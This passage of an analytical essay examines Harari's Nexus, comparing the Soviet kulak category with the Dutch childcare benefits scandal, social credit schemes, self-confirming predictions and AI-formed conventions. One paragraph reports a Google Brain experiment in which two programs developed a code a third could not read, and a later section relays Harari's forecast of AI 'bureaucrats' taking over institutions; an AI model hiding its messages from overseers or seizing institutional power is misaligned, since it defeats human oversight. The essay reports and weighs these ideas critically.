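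Peasants did resist by holding back grain, slaughtering livestock and rioting. But Lewin found that poor peasants, whom the party counted as its allies, reacted to the grain procurements exactly as other producers did, since the price was bad for all of them. Viola's *Peasant Rebels under Stalin* (1996) describes resistance by villages acting together, often with women at the front, rather than by a kulak underground. The secret police recorded 1,307 mass disturbances in 1929 and 13,754 in 1930, so most of the open revolt came after the state had begun its attack.

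James Hughes, who studied Siberia, sees more division inside the village. In *Stalinism in a Russian Province* (1996) he argues that officials won real support from poor and middle peasants by having village meetings shift the grain quotas onto richer neighbours. Some of those peasants had old grudges, and all of them benefited if somebody else supplied the grain. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that villages were united against outsiders. But a vote taken under threat of a collective penalty is poor evidence of class hatred, and no evidence that the richer neighbours were plotting.

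The people labelled kulaks generally didn't think of themselves as a group, either. The Nation describes how Golovina, barred from the Pioneers, the communist organisation for children, made her own version of their red scarf. In a school play, she played a nanny in a kulak household, told her employer that he had sucked the life out of her, and left the stage to loud applause. She wanted to escape the label and had learned to describe kulaks much as Lenin had.

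### Grain, hatred and labour

If there was no kulak conspiracy, historians have to explain the campaign another way. Lewin begins with the grain crisis of the winter of 1927–28. He says the leadership was searching desperately for a way out, and Stalin did not yet know where his policy would lead. Lewin rejects the view that Stalin's policy was the only possible course, since Nikolai Bukharin and others had proposed alternatives. Bruisch also stresses the state's wish to control farm produce. She adds that most peasants who joined the collective farms did so mainly for fear of being called kulaks.

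Viola gives more weight to ideology in *The Unknown Gulag* (2007), her history of the special settlements. According to The Nation's review, she shows local officials who believed Lenin's talk of leeches and vampires, and a party leadership that despised peasants in general. She calls the peasants Russia's internal colony, to be exploited for industry. Forced labour fits this picture, but it was probably not the original motive. According to the review, the settlements were an afterthought, and Iagoda of the OGPU proposed using the exiles to extract timber and minerals in the North once officials had to decide what to do with them. The settlements failed badly as an economic project.

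I think grain explains the timing best. But it doesn't explain why the state exiled families after taking their grain, which is hard to explain without the hatred Viola describes. The local conflicts Hughes describes help explain who was put on the list, but not why the state required one.

Norman Naimark argues in *Stalin's Genocides* (2010) that the campaign against the kulaks should count as genocide. The 1948 UN Genocide Convention covers national, ethnic, racial and religious groups but not social classes, an omission that Naimark attributes partly to Soviet pressure. He also stresses that the regime treated kulak status as hereditary. Critics reply that the state aimed to destroy a class, not to kill everyone in it, and that it later restored some of the exiles' rights. The sociologist Michael Mann has proposed the word "classicide" instead. Much of this dispute is about a legal definition,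 and Harari's argument doesn't depend on the outcome, because people can be killed as members of a group that existed mainly in their persecutors' minds.

### Harari's order of events

Harari's explanation of why the category appeared is less convincing. He says the leadership created the kulak conspiracy to explain resistance to collectivization and the failed harvest of 1931.

The dates do not fit an explanation based on poor harvests, because the kulak category and the campaign against kulaks came first. Lenin gave a figure of two million kulaks in 1918. Tax officials had a legal definition of the exploiting farm in April 1928, when hardly anyone had joined a collective farm, and Stalin announced the liquidation of the class in December 1929. The harvest of 1930 was good. Bruisch dates the run of poor harvests from 1931 to 1933, and by the time it began the largest deportations were already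 under way or finished. The Golovins lost their home in May 1931, before anyone could have blamed them for that summer's crop.

Harari's argument is stronger if the economic failure that came first is the grain shortage of 1927–28, rather than the failure of collectivization. The leadership blamed kulaks for the shortage, so officials already had a culprit when collectivization also failed. Harari is right about the scapegoating of the early 1930s, but he mistakes a later use of the category for its origin.

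"Redefined and imposed" would be more accurate than "invented", but most of Harari's point still holds. The state took "kulak", an insult for moneylenders, and applied it to employers and holders of grain, and finally to almost anyone a local official needed to name. Some of those people were better off than their neighbours, but the state made up the idea that owning a mill or hiring a farmhand made someone an enemy of the country. It sent families like the Golovins to Siberia on that basis.

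## Could AI systems invent categories of people and make them real?

In chapter 8 of *Nexus*, Harari returns to false categories and asks whether computer networks could invent a category of people and make it real, as Soviet officials did with the kulaks. By his definition, computers cannot hold an intersubjective reality because they have no beliefs. But he argues that computers in constant communication can create an "inter-computer reality" without belief, which exists in the data many machines exchange and affects the world outside them.

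One of Harari's examples is Pokémon Go, a game in which a phone shows a cartoon creature on a real street corner. The creature exists only as data shared between servers and phones, but players walk across town to catch it. A more serious example is a website's Google rank, which exists only in the calculations of computers, but a shop that drops down the list loses customers. Harari compares these inter-computer entities to the holy rock in Jerusalem, whose sanctity exists only in human minds, and suggests that people may one day fight wars over them.

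Harari's example involving people is a social credit system, which would give or deduct points for everything a person did. It could produce a class of "low-credit people" whom employers and universities avoided. Its operators would say that the score had only measured these people. Harari thinks this is the usual mistake in algorithmic bias: a system imposes an order on people, and the result passes for a discovery about them. He also suggests that a network might eventually sort people by "some unfathomable computer logic" that matches no human idea of race, class or religion.

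This argument contains three claims that need different evidence: that machines enforce categories people made, that predictions can produce the evidence that confirms them, and that machines can create conventions nobody gave them.

### Machines that enforce human categories

Some of Harari's evidence in chapter 8 concerns biased data. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, studied face-classification programs trained on collections of online photographs. Harari reports that in one collection, 78 percent of the photos were of males, 84 percent were of white people, and George W. Bush appeared more than twice as often as all Black women combined. Such imbalances explain why a program makes mistakes about some groups, but misclassifying faces is very different from creating a class of enemies.

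Harari's example from Iran in chapter 7 is closer. A woman named Maryam was loading shopping into her car when her scarf slipped, and she received a message that the car was under "systematic impoundment" for fifteen days. Australian Book Review quotes him as saying that the system sends such threats within seconds, too fast for any human to review them. But clerics and legislators defined the offence, and cameras only made it much harder to get away with.

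The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a better test, because there the authorities also got the facts about people wrong. Parents in the Netherlands pay a childcare provider, and the tax authority covers part of the cost with an allowance that it pays in advance and settles later. After news broke in 2013 that gangs had used Bulgarian migrants to claim benefits fraudulently, the authority came under strong political pressure to catch cheats.

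The authority was using a risk-classification model by then. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model scored applications for the likelihood of error or fraud. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring files by hand, with no explanation of why a score was high. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

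The model selected files, and people made the decisions that followed. Officials often stopped a family's allowance while they investigated, and many parents could not find out which document was missing. The largest losses came from how the tax authority and the courts interpreted the law. A parent who could not prove payment of a small part of the costs had to return the whole year's allowance, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019. Officials also refused the usual repayment plan to parents they classed as having acted with intent or gross negligence.

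Some of the worst treatment began with officials' suspicions rather than with the model. In 2014 a tax authority team that suspected a childcare agency in Eindhoven stopped the allowances of its customers, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman found that the authority had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the 2020 report of a parliamentary committee, says that officials in such group investigations assumed about 80 percent of the parents were at fault. Like the Soviet targets, this assumption set the share of guilty people before officials had the evidence. The tax authority also kept a database of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters, many of them listed without good reason.

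The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Much like "kulak", the label "fraudster" in a file had consequences for these parents whether or not it was true. But no computer invented the category. Politicians wanted fraudsters found, officials chose the inputs, and judges upheld the penalty. The Soviet leadership openly chose a class of people to destroy and sent armed men, whereas the Dutch state had no such plan and ruined families through debt.

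Software was at least easier to investigate afterwards than a village meeting. Regulators could establish years later that nationality was among the model's inputs, but nobody can now inspect the grudges behind a show of hands in 1930. Such an investigation requires a regulator with the power to demand the records, since the parents didn't know they had a score.

Digital records are also harder to escape. A Dutch parent could not hide a debt attached to a national identification number the way Golovina could hide her origins. Harari proposes in chapter 9 that democracies keep medical, police, banking and insurance databases apart, and calls some inefficiency "a feature, not a bug". Golovina's career is a good argument for this and for his other proposal, that surveillance systems leave people room to change.

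### Social credit in China and Europe

Harari's "low-credit people" are hypothetical, although some readers have taken them for a description of China. The reviewer for Philosophy Now writes, after summarising Harari's fear of scores for conformity, that "China already enforces just such a system". China has no single score for every citizen. "Social credit" there covers several separate things:

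- The courts keep a blacklist of people who fail to comply with judgments, mostly debtors, and bar them from flights and high-speed trains.
- Regulators keep compliance records, mainly on companies.
- Some cities have run points schemes. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, started each resident at 1,000 points.
- Sesame Credit, a commercial score from an affiliate of Alibaba, rewards customers who choose to use it.

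*China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee for the German research institute MERICS, described the system as fragmented. The court blacklist is the part most like a kulak file, because it affects unrelated areas of a person's life. But it punishes a specific act, and a debtor can get off it by paying, an option that an eight-year-old deported in 1931 didn't have.

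The European Union has banned social scoring since February 2, 2025, under Article 5 of its AI Act. The ban covers companies as well as governments. It applies to AI systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

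It is unclear whether this would have stopped the Dutch model. A benefits office that scores benefit claims uses data in the setting it came from, so a lawyer would have to argue that the treatment was disproportionate. But the disproportion came largely from the repayment rule, which was outside the software. The Act classes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as "high-risk", so it regulates them but does not forbid them.

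### Predictions that confirm themselves

Chapter 8 opens with a story that Alexander Solzhenitsyn told about a party conference under Stalin. The audience stood to applaud him, and nobody dared to stop. After eleven minutes the director of a paper factory sat down, and the secret police arrested him that night. Harari treats the applause as a loyalty test that stopped working once people knew about it, because they would clap regardless of how they felt.

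The philosopher Ian Hacking called this kind of interaction a looping effect. In "The Looping Effects of Human Kinds" (1995), he argued that classifying people differs from classifying quarks because people can learn how others classify them and change in response. They then no longer fit the old description, so the experts revise it. Multiple personality was one of his main examples. The first patients in the modern wave of diagnoses had two or three personalities. Within about a decade the average was seventeen, as therapists and patients learned what to expect of each other.

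A loop can also make a description less accurate. Some peasants hired fewer long-term workers to avoid the kulak label, which made the label fit them less well, whereas Golovina came to accept it as a child.

Other feedback loops don't depend on anyone's awareness. Suppose a benefits office covers two districts, each with 10,000 claimants and errors in 5 percent of claims. For historical reasons, it randomly checks 800 claims in the first district and 200 in the second.

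| | District A | District B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims with an error | 500 | 500 |
| Checks | 800 | 200 |
| Errors found | 40 | 10 |
| Errors found per check | 5% | 5% |

A manager who ranks districts by cases found will conclude that A is four times as bad. If the office divides next year's 1,000 checks in proportion to those cases, A gets 800 again, and the checks find 40 and 10 cases again. The imbalance can last indefinitely without growing, and each year's figures seem to support it. Dividing the cases by the number of checks corrects the mistake, because the rate is 5% in both districts.

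The repair works only if officials choose claims at random within each district and judge them all by the same standard. If inspectors in A have learned to expect fraud and look harder for it, the rate per check will be biased too. The loop can also worsen over time. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically how software that sends police where they have already found crime can send them back to the same neighbourhood more and more often, regardless of the true crime rates. Their correction gives less weight to incidents found in places the police already visit often.

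No division will help when the penalty itself causes the trouble. A parent whose allowance stopped could fall behind with the childcare provider, and would then really lack proof of payment. In a simple model, 6 percent of families would fall into arrears if the office left them alone, and each percentage point of predicted risk brings harsher treatment that adds half a point to the actual rate. If the predicted percentage is *p*, the actual percentage is 6 + 0.5*p*.

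The office first predicts 6 percent and observes 9. It updates its prediction to 9 and observes 10.5, then updates again and observes 11.25, and the numbers eventually settle at 12. From then on the prediction is exactly right every year, but half of the arrears exist only because of it.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed the general theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In ordinary machine learning the data come from a fixed distribution, but in their theory the distribution depends on the model in use. They call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own use generates, as the 12 percent prediction is. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people's behaviour responds weakly enough to the predictions and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. In the example, the response of half a point is weak enough,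 but with a response of more than one point the numbers would keep rising.

They also showed that a stable model need not be the best one when its effects on the data are taken into account. This makes Harari's distinction between discovering a truth and imposing an order much more precise. It also means that an office cannot tell from a good accuracy record which of the two it has done. To find out, it would have to treat some high-risk families normally, preferably chosen at random, and see what happened to them.

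### Conventions among machines

As evidence that computers can create something together, Harari cites an experiment at Google Brain, Google's former AI research group. Two programs had to exchange encrypted messages while a third tried to read them. The engineers had not taught the pair any method of encryption, but after about fifteen thousand exchanges the two had a code the third could not break.

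A newer experiment studied something closer to a social convention. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into groups of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, two agents paired at random each chose a name, usually a single letter, from a shared list. They gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent could see only its own recent rounds, and the instructions did not mention that it belonged to a larger group.

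The groups still settled on one shared name. This happened with all four models tested, which were three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The groups could also develop a bias that their members lacked. Even when single agents showed no initial preference between two names, groups settled on one particular name much more often than chance would predict. A large enough minority of agents that always used a different name could get all the others to switch to it, though the size needed varied greatly between models.

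Given Harari's argument, the group bias is the most worrying result, because a company that tested each agent separately would not find it. But the letters in the experiment did not refer to people. The experiment did not show agents applying a convention to people or passing it on through records, or an institution acting on it, and all three would have to happen for a convention to become something like "kulak".

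The experiment does help with a common objection to *Nexus*. The reviewer in Barcelona Metròpolis complains that Harari credits AI with agency and intent it lacks, since a system does nothing unless humans give it a goal. The researchers did set the goal in this experiment, which was to match names. But nobody chose which name would win, so humans can set a system's goal without choosing the outcome.

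Harari has since put more weight on the institutions that would act on such an outcome. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Gardels for Noema, he says that people should worry about "the AI bureaucrats, not the Terminators". He compares them to a tax lawyer, who would be helpless on the savannah but has enormous power inside a legal system.

Harari expanded on this in his 2026 Tanner Lecture at Linacre College, Oxford. According to the summary in Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, he answered the objection that AI succeeds only in narrow environments such as chess by saying that human intelligence also depends on an environment. He compared the data-rich world people have built to the oxygen that ancient microbes released into the atmosphere. The recording's description calls AIs "native bureaucrats", able to remember every law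 and transaction, and lists bank loans, university admissions, prison sentences and military strikes among the decisions they could take over.

The lecture describes how a convention among machines could become a category imposed on people. If many banks and employers used agents that exchanged assessments of applicants, a shared label could spread among the agents and lead those banks and employers to refuse people loans and jobs. This is plausible, but it is still a forecast, because neither the Dutch case nor the naming experiment is an example of machines inventing a class of people and imposing it. In the Dutch case, a state used software to enforce a category that humans had created. In the naming experiment, machines formed a convention, but it had no human victims.

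### Doubt, oversight and correction

Harari's first remedy is to train computers to recognise and signal their own fallibility. He cites Socrates on the value of being able to say "I don't know". This training would help with uncertain individual cases, such as a benefits claim with incomplete papers, but it would not reveal a feedback loop. The office in the arrears example would have good reason to trust its 12 percent figure, because the figure was right.

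He also wants humans to supervise the machines, though he knows how weak supervision can be. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing, it required written warnings about possible bias. Harari calls this "an empty gesture", because the court never explained how judges should exercise caution. Dutch officials reviewed the high-scoring files by hand, but this did not protect the parents. In the Noema interview, Gardels asked Harari about Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. Harari described two accounts, both with a human in the loop. In one, officers largely followed the machine, and in the other, analysts checked its suggestions thoroughly. He said he was not sure which to believe.

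Australian Book Review quotes Harari's proposal for institutions that "combine the powers of humans and computers" to check that algorithms are safe and fair. He accepts that an algorithm used to vet other algorithms needs vetting too, and concludes that there is no purely technical solution. He would rather rely on "living institutions" that can respond to new threats than on rules written in advance for dangers nobody can foresee.

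Reviewers disagree about how useful this is. Konch (2025), in *Review of "Nexus"*, finds Harari cautiously optimistic and approves of the call for wise regulation. The Listener dismisses the book as full of "wild assumptions, truisms and hot reckons". The historian Daniel Immerwahr, in *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision*, asks a better question: whether such an alarming warning helps anyone avoid the danger. Harari sometimes makes this harder to answer. He told Gardels that people who expect built-in safety mechanisms and regulations to be enough have misunderstood what an AI agent is, which is in tension with his own proposals.

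The Dutch institutions eventually corrected the error, but slowly. The ombudsman reported in August 2017, and the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule more than two years later, after journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing the case. Ordinary administrative steps would have helped earlier. The tax authority could have told parents which document was missing and made repayment proportionate to the mistake.
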